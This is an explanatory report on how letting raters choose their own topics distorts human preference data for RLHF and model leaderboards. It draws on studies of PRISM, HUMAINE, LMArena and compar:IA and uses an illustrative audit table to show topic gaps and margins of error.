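# Topic selection effects and gaps in crowdsourced preference data

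## What is preference data, and why does it matter who picks the topic?

Preference data is a record of people's judgments about which of several AI responses is better. Each entry holds a prompt (the text somebody typed), two or more responses from language models, and either the response a person preferred or the scores they gave. The people who judge are called raters, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary chatbot users. Developers use these judgments to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to rank models on public leaderboards.

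In many preference datasets, the rater also writes the prompt. Someone opens a site, types a question on any subject, reads two answers and picks one. This is cheap, and it captures questions that people really have. But most of the ratings end up on subjects that interest the site's users, and each subject is rated mostly by the people drawn to it. A topic selection effect is any distortion of preference data caused by raters choosing their own topics. It can produce a topic gap, which is a subject with too few ratings, or ratings from too narrow a group of people, to learn from reliably. Adding ratings doesn't necessarily fix both problems. If tax law had too few ratings, ten thousand more from accountants would fix the shortage, but the ratings would still come from too narrow a group.

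Preference data matters most where no automatic check exists. A program can test whether a sum is right but not whether a story is engaging, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives creativity, pace and plot as examples of what only a preference can capture. Other models now supply many of these judgments, but Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive moat. Lambert also knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods. Outsiders therefore have to study the problem through research datasets and public comparison sites.

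### From a typed prompt to a reward model

A comparison is one judgment between two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use one as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. In it, a person asks a chat system whether it knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers GPT-4's answer.

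*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how developers use such comparisons. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train a language model to imitate those answers. Next, raters compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained in the first step. In this last step, the reward model replaces the raters, and it scores responses on any subject, including subjects the raters' comparisons didn't cover.

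To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. The sign $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a rater picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ on that prompt. $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

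Nobody observes the true scores, so developers fit a model $r_\theta$ to approximate them, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. They choose $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, and $i$ indexes them. If the half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points higher than the Zuma answer, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum. If it scores the Zuma answer two points higher, the comparison adds about 2.13, and training adjusts the parameters strongly toward favoring the Ramaphosa answer.

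The loss is an average over comparisons, so a subject with a hundred times as many comparisons gets a hundred times the weight, regardless of its importance. The number of comparisons can also overstate how well a subject is covered. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so 36 comparisons about tax could all come from one question. The pairs from one prompt were so closely related that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the training data as if they were independent.

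The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The South African comparison therefore doesn't show how either answer compares with an answer to a different question. What makes a response good also varies by subject. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. A reward model trained on many summaries and few stories has to score stories largely by what it learned from other kinds of writing.

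The formula also has no variable for the rater, so the score depends only on the prompt and the response.

### Who takes part, what they ask, what they see

Before a comparison reaches that loss, three selections have shaped it.

One choice is who rates the responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test, while Wang and colleagues' dataset drew on more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the questions a designer faces about raters: how many to use, what qualifications to require, and whether to draw them at random or make them represent the wider population. The list also covers instructions, quality checks and ways of combining judgments, but not where the prompts come from.

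Someone also has to choose the prompt, which determines the topic. When raters write their own prompts, they make this choice separately in each of thousands of conversations, and no one person controls the overall selection.

The last is the choice of responses to show the rater. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model never produces the religious reply, no comparison can show that anyone wanted it. Across 21 models, in 60 to 80% of cases, none of four sampled responses leaned towards traditional values or towards "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security), though many people in the team's five-country survey preferred such replies. For this reason,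 the team deliberately varied the responses in its Community Alignment dataset.

This report is about what people ask and how that interacts with who takes part. A narrow range of responses is a separate problem that would remain even if every topic had plenty of ratings from every kind of person.

### Free choice, a nudge, or an assignment

compar:IA, a public comparison site run by the French government, leaves the prompt entirely to the visitor. People type what they like, see two unlabelled answers and may vote for one. They need no account and receive no pay. By February 2026, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, the site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, about 89% of the data in French. The site does suggest prompts to people who can't think of one, but visitors use the suggestions for less than 6% of queries.

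Even when users choose their own topics, the setting influences what they ask, so their prompts are not a neutral sample of what people ask chatbots. Termignon and colleagues point out that visitors to a comparison site may write short prompts to test the models, and that the service's presentation may encourage questions about French language and culture. They also warn that people hold back confidential and work-related prompts because these may become public.

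A collector can instead name a type of subject and leave the details to the rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), asking raters for a mix of open conversations, conversations about their values and conversations about something controversial. This shifts the overall mix towards subjects the researchers care about, but raters still choose what to bring up within each type, so the subjects still depend on who the raters are.

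In the third arrangement, raters don't choose the prompts. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of just over 40,000 samples from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang and colleagues drew general and scientific prompts from WildChat, a large archive of real chatbot conversations, and sampled them by topic and complexity. They drew coding and multilingual prompts from a second archive, ShareGPT, and sampled those by language. Three to five independent raters judged each item. Raters could be given questions on subjects that didn't interest them, although the science and coding items went only to people with a relevant degree or work experience.

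Assigning prompts to raters stops their own interests from determining the topics, but the topics still aren't neutral, because the prompts in those archives came from other people who had picked their own subjects. The programming languages in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, appear in roughly the proportions found in ShareGPT, with Python at 38%. InstructGPT's contractors likewise judged mostly prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted. For most of the project, the company picked those customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

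There are decent reasons to let raters pick their topics. Someone judging a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger wanted, and OpenAI's team acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Having one person write the prompts and another judge the responses also makes long conversations impractical, because the judge has to be there to write the next message. However, Lambert records an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the writer of a prompt should judge the responses at all, since a writer may reward flattery.

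### Confounder, overlap and target distribution

To see the problem with letting raters choose their own topics, suppose a site has two groups of raters, nurses and cooks, and two topics, medicines and recipes. Nurses mostly ask about medicines and like precise, technical answers. Cooks mostly ask about recipes and like short, friendly ones. In the resulting data, technical answers win on medicines and short answers win on recipes.

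Perhaps questions about medicines call for technical answers, or perhaps nurses prefer technical answers on every subject and happened to supply most of the ratings on medicines. In the second case, occupation is a confounder, meaning that it influences both which prompt a rater writes and which response the rater prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a similar example, in which medical experts ask about niche topics, get replies full of jargon and also happen to like jargon. Assigning prompts to raters at random would stop occupation from being a confounder. Nurses and cooks would still disagree, and averaging their preferences might please neither group, but the disagreement would be visible within each topic.

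If the site knows each rater's occupation, it can compare nurses' and cooks' preferences on medicines, as long as some cooks have asked about medicines. The comparison requires overlap, which statisticians also call positivity. Overlap means that every kind of rater has some chance of judging every kind of prompt and response. If no cook ever asks about medicines, the site can't learn from the data which answers cooks would prefer on that topic, even if it collects more ratings from nurses.

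Literal overlap is practically impossible for language because almost every prompt is unique and usually judged by at most one person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for overlap in the underlying features that drive people's preferences, such as the topic of the prompt or the tone and length of the response. This requirement is weaker, but it assumes that somebody has identified the right features. They think the cleanest design is to assign prompts and responses at random across a representative population.

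Whether a dataset is unbalanced depends on its target distribution, which is the mix of people and topics that the collector wants the data to represent. If the site's data will train an assistant for hospital staff, nurses asking about medicines are close to the right mix. The same data is a poor match for an assistant for the public, because most people who ask it about medicines will be patients, including cooks.

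Stated targets usually specify only which people the data should represent. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) is unusually exact about this. It targets US adults and selects panels of 145 raters from the PRISM pool to match them on seven attributes, including age, education and religion, to within a tenth of each proportion. None of the seven attributes covers what the raters talked about.

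### Why a balanced panel can still produce unbalanced topics

Suppose the site now recruits nurses and cooks in exactly the proportions it wants. The share of conversations on a given topic $t$ is

$$P(t) = \sum_{g} P(g)\,P(t \mid g)$$

where $g$ runs over the groups, $P(g)$ is the share of conversations that come from group $g$, and $P(t \mid g)$ is how often members of that group bring up topic $t$. Recruitment controls $P(g)$. The raters control $P(t \mid g)$. If neither nurses nor cooks feel like asking about tenancy law, tenancy law stays close to empty however carefully the site fills its places.

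A dataset whose raters are balanced overall can still be unbalanced on a given topic. For example, nurses' share of the ratings on medicines depends on how often they bring up medicines compared with cooks. Even a perfectly balanced panel can therefore have hardly any ratings on tenancy law and a lopsided set of raters on medicines.

HUMAINE, a model-ranking project from the research-recruitment company Prolific, uses this design at full scale. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people across 22 demographic groups in the US and UK, collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group, and adjusted the results to census figures. An algorithm chose which models to pair, but participants were "free to select their own conversation topic".

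The most striking result from Petrova and colleagues is that model rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or political affiliation. A model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Older and younger people may well prefer different answers to the same question, but they may also have asked about different things. A model that is good at the questions young people ask would rank higher among them even if every age group judged answers the same way. The researchers' statistical model adjusts for age, ethnicity and politics but not topic, so its estimates can't separate these two explanations.

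## Do different groups of people choose different topics?

Topic choice can explain a gap like HUMAINE's only if different groups ask about different things. PRISM records who its raters are and what they asked, and Kirk and colleagues used it to test whether different people start different conversations with chatbots.

They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late November and December 2023. Each participant filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country, and was then asked to hold six conversations, two of each type (open, values and controversy). Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The British and American samples roughly match their censuses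 on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere the team ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop countries with many online workers from dominating their regions' samples.

### Sorting the prompts and counting who wrote them

To find the topics, Kirk and colleagues used a language model to turn each opening prompt into a list of 768 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar numbers. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and used an algorithm to find dense clumps of at least 80 prompts. This produced 22 topics, the largest with 816 prompts and the smallest, about wars, with 84. Roughly 30% of prompts didn't fit any topic, so the results don't include them.

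The method uses only the opening of each conversation, which can make people seem more alike than they are. The team notes that participants asked for a model's view on abortion more often than they stated their own, and that a conversation that opens with "Hi, how are you?" can turn to any topic.

For each topic, the team calculated an over-representation factor, which compares a group's share of the prompts on that topic with its share of the whole sample:

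$$\text{factor}_{g,t} = \frac{N_{g,t}/N_t}{b_g}$$

$N_t$ is the number of prompts on topic $t$, $N_{g,t}$ is the number of those prompts that members of group $g$ wrote, and $b_g$ is the group's share of the sample. A factor of 1 means that the group raises the topic in proportion to its share of the sample.

Women wrote 168 of the 286 prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 58.7%, and make up 48% of the sample, so their factor is 0.587 / 0.48, or about 1.2. Non-binary people wrote 14, or 4.9%, and make up 2% of the sample, so their factor is about 2.4. Men are half the sample and wrote at most 104, so their factor is at most about 0.7. The figure for non-binary people is uncertain because it is based on only 14 prompts and a rounded percentage. Still, a fifth of their prompts fell under this topic, compared with roughly 4% of women's.

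### What the regressions found

The factor can't separate traits that go together. If the older people in a sample are also more religious, both groups will seem keen on the same topics. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression for each topic, which in simplified notation is:

$$y^{t}_{i,c} = \alpha^{t} + \beta^{t}_{\text{gender}} + \beta^{t}_{\text{age}} + \beta^{t}_{\text{region}} + \beta^{t}_{\text{ethnicity}} + \beta^{t}_{\text{religion}} + \beta^{t}_{\text{type}} + \varepsilon_{i,c}$$

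The outcome $y$ is 1 if participant $i$ opened conversation $c$ with a prompt on topic $t$, and 0 otherwise. $\alpha$ is a baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Each $\beta$ is the coefficient for a group the participant belongs to, or for the type of conversation. It gives the difference in the chance of raising the topic compared with a reference group, with the other traits held fixed. The reference groups are men, people aged 18 to 24, people born in the US, White participants and the non-religious. A coefficient of 0.03 for women on recipes would mean that women are three percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to ask about recipes. The team calculated its margins of error by person because each person contributed several conversations, which may not be independent.

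The 22 regressions contain 638 coefficients for demographic traits, and 73 of them were significant at the 99% level, while chance alone would produce about six. So demographics do affect what people bring up, though 89% of the coefficients showed no clear effect. The type of conversation mattered far more, with 37 of its 44 coefficients significant.

Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did. People over 55 asked more often about elections and travel, and less often about relationships and finding work, than people under 25. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from almost every other region.

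Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to raise the conflict between Israel and Palestine, which were at war while the team collected its data. However, 94% of these participants came from Israel and 57% described themselves as Jewish. The regression can't separate the effects of nationality, religion and ethnicity, and the result provides almost no evidence about people in Egypt or Jordan.

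### People who ask the same thing

A topic as broad as "Job Search" can contain very different questions from different people, so Kirk and colleagues also looked for neighbourhoods, which are sets of opening prompts that mean nearly the same thing. One includes "Thoughts on the Palestinian-Israeli conflict?" and "What do you think about Israel vs Palestine?" They found 273 neighbourhoods, which average just under four prompts each and together hold about a thousand of the 8,011 prompts.

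The researchers measured how mixed the participants in each neighbourhood were by gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. They used entropy, which is zero when everyone belongs to the same group and rises as the mix becomes more even. They then compared each neighbourhood with random samples of the same size drawn from all the participants. After allowing for a margin of error, 84% of the neighbourhoods were at least as mixed as random sampling would give. For example, 14 participants asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious.

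This is good evidence that many kinds of people ask some of the same questions, but weaker evidence about topics in general. Three or four prompts are too few to show much about who tends to ask a question, so a neighbourhood that small could fail the test only if it was very uniform. A prompt also counted only if it closely matched somebody else's, which favours short and generic messages. With the strictest matching, the three largest neighbourhoods were all greetings.

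The uniform neighbourhoods are more informative. Mostly White participants in the US discussed American gun laws, and White participants in the UK discussed Scottish independence and Brexit. Participants in Australia and New Zealand discussed treaties on indigenous rights, and those in Latin America discussed Mexican, Argentinian and Chilean politics. By contrast, the neighbourhoods on abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict were among the largest and included people from many countries.

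A lopsided set of raters can do harm because people like different answers. Kirk and colleagues found that scores varied widely even when the question hardly did. Across 124 sets of near-identical prompts with near-identical responses, the highest and lowest scores in each set were 36 points apart on average. In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same response to the same prompt, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. For example, three people who asked whether God exists all received the answer "yes" from the model Flan-T5-XXL, and one gave it 71 while the other two gave it 17.

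Some of that gap comes from how people use a slider. Eight participants who typed "hello" got the same polite greeting back, and their scores for it ranged from 21 to 100. It's hard to believe they disagreed that strongly about the greeting. Kirk and colleagues compared this with 44 cases in which one person rated identical responses, whose scores differed by only 6 points on average. But those responses came from different models answering the same prompt, so the person could see both at once and give them matching scores. The comparison shows that individuals can be consistent within a conversation, but not how much of the 35-point gap is real disagreement about content.

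### A second look at PRISM

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, re-examined PRISM's 22 topics with a simpler method, the chi-squared test. It compares the number of prompts each group wrote on a topic with the number expected if group and topic were unrelated. The table lists some of the differences they found.

| Topic | Who raised it relatively often |
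|---|---|
| Job search | Younger people |
| Elections and parties | Older people, men, people in the Americas |
| Abortion | People in the Americas |
| Immigration | People in the Americas and Europe |
| Climate change | Older people, workers, retired people |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | Women, non-binary people |
| AI and machine learning | Men |
| Popular culture, including sport | Men |
| Recipes and cooking | Women |
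| Travel | Women, people with more education |
| Religion and spirituality | Black participants, men |
| Relationships | People in Africa, students, full-time workers |
| Weather | Older people, people unfamiliar with chatbots |

The list is longer than the one from the regressions partly because the test is less strict. It examines one trait at a time, so a difference by education might really be a difference by age or country. The threshold was also looser, at the 5% level after correcting for the number of tests. The last row covers experience with chatbots, a trait that few collectors try to balance. If newcomers ask about different things from experienced users, a comparison site that attracts enthusiasts will have too few conversations about newcomers' subjects, whatever its mix of ages and genders.

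These differences aren't big enough to reliably reveal a user's demographic group. Neplenbroek and colleagues showed PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, and asked it to pick the user's age band, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, marital status and level of English. The baseline was to guess the most common answer every time, and Kimi beat it on only two of the seven traits: gender (59% correct against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). On age, Kimi got 51% against the baseline's 53%, and it never guessed that a user was over 55.

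Kimi saw the whole conversation, including the user's spelling and phrasing, so its success with English proficiency probably had little to do with topic. Its failures don't prove that the conversations contain no clues, because a different model or a longer history might do better. The team switched off Kimi's extended reasoning, and the simple classifiers they trained on the internal activity of two smaller models usually beat the benchmarks slightly. Even so, if most topics clearly belonged to one group, a capable model should have done better.

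Most of *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* instead examines whether a model's advice changes with what the user talked about earlier. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics to real conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the model's answer better than the user's demographics did. After talk of finding a job, for instance, models recommended asking for lower pay, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower figures. These findings are about model outputs, so they don't show that people prefer different responses on different topics, or that raters drawn to a topic have unusual tastes.

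### Everyday use of ChatGPT

PRISM's participants were paid to talk, and most of their conversations began with an instruction about values or controversy. People's own chat histories are a better guide to what they ask outside a study. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their histories, containing 202,590 conversations in total, and asked each person's age and gender.

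The study found surprisingly few firm differences between men and women. When the conversations were sorted into OpenAI's 24 standard categories, no gender gap in any country was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When an algorithm found narrower topics, the only significant gender gap was in Brazil, where men used ChatGPT more than women for programming and technology. Two age gaps were also significant. People aged 18 to 25 talked more than those over 36 about education in Brazil and about programming in Pakistan.

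The other gaps may not be zero. Half of the participants had 60 conversations or fewer, while a quarter had more than 193, so a few heavy users can shift the average for a whole group. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella allowed for this by resampling people instead of conversations, which gives realistic but wide margins of error. In Pakistan, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's, but the gap wasn't statistically significant, because only 50 of the Pakistani participants were women.

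Topics differed more visibly between countries. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Finance and ways of earning money made up 17.7% of conversations in India but 3.3% in Nigeria. Religion was a distinct theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. Some of these differences may come from the method, since the researchers ran the algorithm separately in each country and then matched the topics by keywords in their labels.

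Groups can also differ in what they ask about within a topic that everyone raises. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined health conversations in the same four countries. In Brazil, questions about symptoms made up 14.9% of health conversations among 18-to-25-year-olds and 21.6% among those over 36, while younger people asked relatively more about fitness and emotional wellbeing. A dataset could have plenty of health ratings from every age group and still get most of its symptom ratings from older people.

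### Social class

Most preference datasets that record anything about raters record age and gender, which are easy to ask about. Social class gets less attention. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and US, asked them to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and collected 6,482 prompts they had previously sent to chatbots. It counted steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

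Middle- and upper-class people used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class people used them more for brainstorming, general chat and general-knowledge questions. Higher-class people also used them more for work and study, and lower-class people more for entertainment. This fits with *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same title as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's, which found in a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations that educated people in well-paid professions used it more for work.

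Both differences in *The AI Gap* are highly statistically significant but small. The test results convert to a Cramér's V of about 0.1 in each case, where 0 means class and use are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly. Bassignana and colleagues expect larger differences in the general population than among the online workers they surveyed.

The evidence on class and topic choice comes from reading clusters, not from a statistical test. Translation, mental health, medical advice and writing came up in all three classes, while clusters about holiday destinations and inclusivity were distinctive of the upper class. More often, the classes asked different questions about the same subject. Lower-class participants asked how to reduce debt, while upper-class participants asked how long to invest for. Questions about work were about finding jobs that need no experience in the lower class and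 managing a team in the upper class. When asking about food, one lower-class participant wanted to reheat chicken wings, and one upper-class participant wanted a wine to go with red tuna belly.

The questions about work would probably all fall under one of PRISM's 22 topics, and that topic would look well mixed. How strong the selection appears therefore depends on how finely someone divides the topics.

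Lower-class participants also used chatbots less often, so a site that relies on volunteers will probably collect less data from them. Yet Bassignana and colleagues point out that human preference data matters more for the tasks these participants favoured, such as brainstorming, than for the maths and summarizing that better-off users favoured, which often have reference answers.

### Choosing from a list

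People have topic preferences when they talk to each other as well as to chatbots. In *Who Is Missing?*, Kwak, An and Park (2022) studied 2,232 recorded conversations between Koreans, which a government institute had collected for language technology. Applicants chose their subject in advance from 15 everyday topics or 13 news articles. Men tended to choose sports, and interest in family and health rose with age. Teenage boys often chose their hopes for the future, while teenage girls more often chose school.

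Kwak and colleagues inferred from the pattern of choices that the groups differ, but they didn't report a test of one group against another. They did test whether each group chose differently when talking to a stranger instead of a friend or relative, and found a significant difference only for women in their forties. The preferences therefore seem fairly stable regardless of who the other person is.

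The list itself also affected what people chose, though. Earlier research on Korean news reading had found that women strongly favour cultural news and that men in their fifties strongly favour politics. Neither preference showed up here. The institute's "culture" article was about immigration, which may be why it didn't attract the people who usually read about books and films. When a collector offers a menu of topics, people's choices partly depend on how well the items match their labels.

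### How big is the effect?

PRISM's regressions explain an average of only 3% of the variation in what people choose to talk about, from under 1% for AI and machine learning to 11% for relationships. These figures include the effect of the instructions, so demographics alone explain even less. Taken at face value, the results suggest that demographics have little effect on topic choice.

But explained variation is the wrong measure for this purpose. Suppose that half the raters are women, that 2% of all prompts are about some topic, and that no man raises it. Women then raise it 4% of the time. Every rating on that topic would come from a woman, yet gender would explain only about 2% of the variation, because nearly all of the women's prompts are also about something else.

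On most topics, the makeup of the raters shifts only modestly. Women wrote 59% of PRISM's prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity, compared with the 48% expected from their numbers, one of the clearer differences in the data. Men still wrote about a third. Modest differences like this are usual for gender and age, both in PRISM and in people's own chat histories. The strong cases mostly involve subjects tied to a place or an identity, such as Scottish independence, American gun laws or Urdu translation, where nearly all the raters may come from one country.

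These findings cover only traits that surveys usually record. PRISM's regressions include no measure of a person's occupation, hobbies or opinions, so a nurse and a cook of the same age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region would look identical. Its 158 prompts about abortion came from 158 different people. If those people feel more strongly about abortion than the participants who never mentioned it, the ratings come from an unusual group, even if that group is demographically mixed.

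## Which subjects end up with little feedback?

A collector can find the topic gaps in a dataset by building a table with a row for each topic and a column for each group of raters. The collector then counts the ratings in each cell and compares the counts with the target distribution.

### An audit table

Suppose a site has gathered 10,000 comparisons to train an assistant for the general public. Its owners want the topic shares in the last column of the table below, with each topic's ratings coming about equally from three age groups. The numbers are made up.

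| Topic | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55+ | All ratings | Share of ratings | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,100 | 1,500 | 200 | 4,800 | 48% | 10% |
| Recipes | 900 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 25% |
| Medicines | 500 | 600 | 500 | 1,600 | 16% | 40% |
| Pensions | 0 | 30 | 510 | 540 | 5.4% | 15% |
| Tenancy law | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 0.6% | 10% |

The cell for under-35s and pensions is empty, so the site has no evidence about which answers on pensions they would prefer. They may still ask about pensions occasionally. When something happens zero times in $n$ tries, a common rule of thumb is that its true rate is at most about $3/n$. Under-35s supplied 4,540 ratings, so as many as 3 in 4,540 could concern pensions in the long run, and ten times as much data might include up to 30 such ratings.

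Tenancy law has ratings from every age group, but the cells are thin. Suppose the owners want to know how often one model beats another on this topic. If the models win a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For two evenly matched models, the margin of error from all 60 ratings is about 13 percentage points. A model that won 55% of them might have a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 68%. This assumes that every rating compares the same two models, which rarely happens on a site that tests dozens.

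Pensions have 540 ratings, enough to bring the margin of error down to about 4 points. But 94% of them come from people over 55, so the result is a fairly precise estimate of what older people like. If younger people want different answers, the small margin is misleading.

Medicines fall furthest short of their target in percentage points, but this shortfall is the easiest to deal with. Each age group gave at least 500 ratings on medicines, so the owners can give those ratings more weight. A topic's share of the data and its number of ratings are therefore worth checking separately.

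Even a cell with five hundred ratings may hold less information than it seems to, because the ratings could come from ten enthusiasts or from one question that hundreds of people typed. The owners should therefore also count distinct raters and distinct prompts. They should count ratings rather than conversations, because many visitors leave without voting. compar:IA, for example, has collected fewer than half as many votes as prompts. If people vote less often on some subjects than on others, each subject's share of the prompts will differ from its share of the ratings.

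### What people bring to open voting sites

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a widely used public site where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They used a language model to describe each prompt in a few words, sorted the descriptions into 400 clusters, and grouped the clusters under 53 categories and eight broad headings.

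About 30% of the prompts were about software development or AI. The team concludes that developers and AI practitioners are over-represented on the site. This is probably right, but they inferred it from the prompts rather than from anything voters said about themselves.

An older release of the site's data also had a technical slant. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) sorted 18,319 English comparisons from that release by topic. Engineering and technology made up 27%, computer science and AI another 10%, and health 3.5%.

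Developers can also learn very little about any subject from many of the newer votes. Over a thousand prompts were only a greeting, and visitors picked a winner 79% of the time, even though the two replies were often nearly the same. Visitors also asked 205 times, with only small changes in wording, how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", which would look like decent coverage of spelling in an audit table.

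With 400 clusters, the average cluster has about 340 votes, and each of the 53 models appears in about 13 of them. Jung and colleagues tried between 100 and 600 clusters. More clusters gave more specific topics, but the chance that two models' scores overlapped rose almost linearly. A collector who wants to find gaps in narrow subjects will therefore have less evidence about each subject.

compar:IA attracts a different crowd. Termignon and colleagues report these shares for some of its subjects:

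| Subject | Share |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | 17.7% |
| Education | 14.3% |
| Business, economics and finance | 10.1% |
| Politics and government | 6.4% |
| Law and justice | 3.5% |
| Health and medicine | 3.2% |
| Daily life and home | 2.8% |
| Food and cooking | 2.5% |

The underlying counts add up to about 820,000, but the site has only about 600,000 prompts, so some prompts probably have more than one label. The share of prompts that touch on health could therefore be somewhat higher than 3.2%.

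The team suspects that heavy use in schools and universities explains why science and education lead. That use is likely to grow, because Pix, a national platform for learning digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026. Those students could add a huge number of ratings, which would shrink the share about adult subjects such as pensions.

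Search Arena shows how much a site's design can affect what users ask about. It was a separate tab on the Chatbot Arena website where both models could search the web. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes there over seven weeks in spring 2025. The largest topics among the English prompts were comparisons of technology products (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%). Health and shopping came up less often.

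The researchers then used language models to find differences between prompts from the search tab and prompts from the ordinary chat tab, and checked them on samples of 100. Requests for programming help made up 23% of the chat sample and 8% of the search sample. Creative writing made up 20% and 5%, and requests for current facts 25% and 61%. Some of this may be because different people used each tab. Still, a collector who wants fewer programming questions might greatly reduce their share by changing what the site offers.

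Outsiders can count the ratings on a topic at all three sites, but they can't tell much about who gave them. Voters on compar:IA and LMArena are anonymous. Miroyan and colleagues could estimate users' countries from their internet addresses (18.7% were in the United States and 9.9% in Russia), but not their ages or occupations. An audit of these sites can therefore find topics with few ratings, but it will miss most topics rated by only one group.

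### HUMAINE: balanced people, unbalanced topics

HUMAINE does have information about its raters. Prolific balanced them by age, ethnicity and politics, but they chose their own topics. Each message they typed went to two anonymous models, which answered side by side. After at least three turns, the raters picked the better model or declared a tie, first on four qualities and then overall.

Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the conversations afterwards. It classed 71.5% as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. The most common subjects were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%), cooking and food (7.6%) and creative arts (7.5%). This mix is much closer than LMArena's to what a cross-section of adults might talk about, but it is skewed towards simple requests for information.

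The 71.5% is approximate. The instructions to GPT-4.1 included a sample answer with "information seeking" filled in, which may have nudged it towards that label. The instructions also listed 20 subjects to choose from, but the results contain 41, so the model evidently gave answers that weren't on the list.

Balancing the groups one at a time also left few observations for some combinations of groups. Only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, and 54 from its Asian supporters. With 26 comparisons, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

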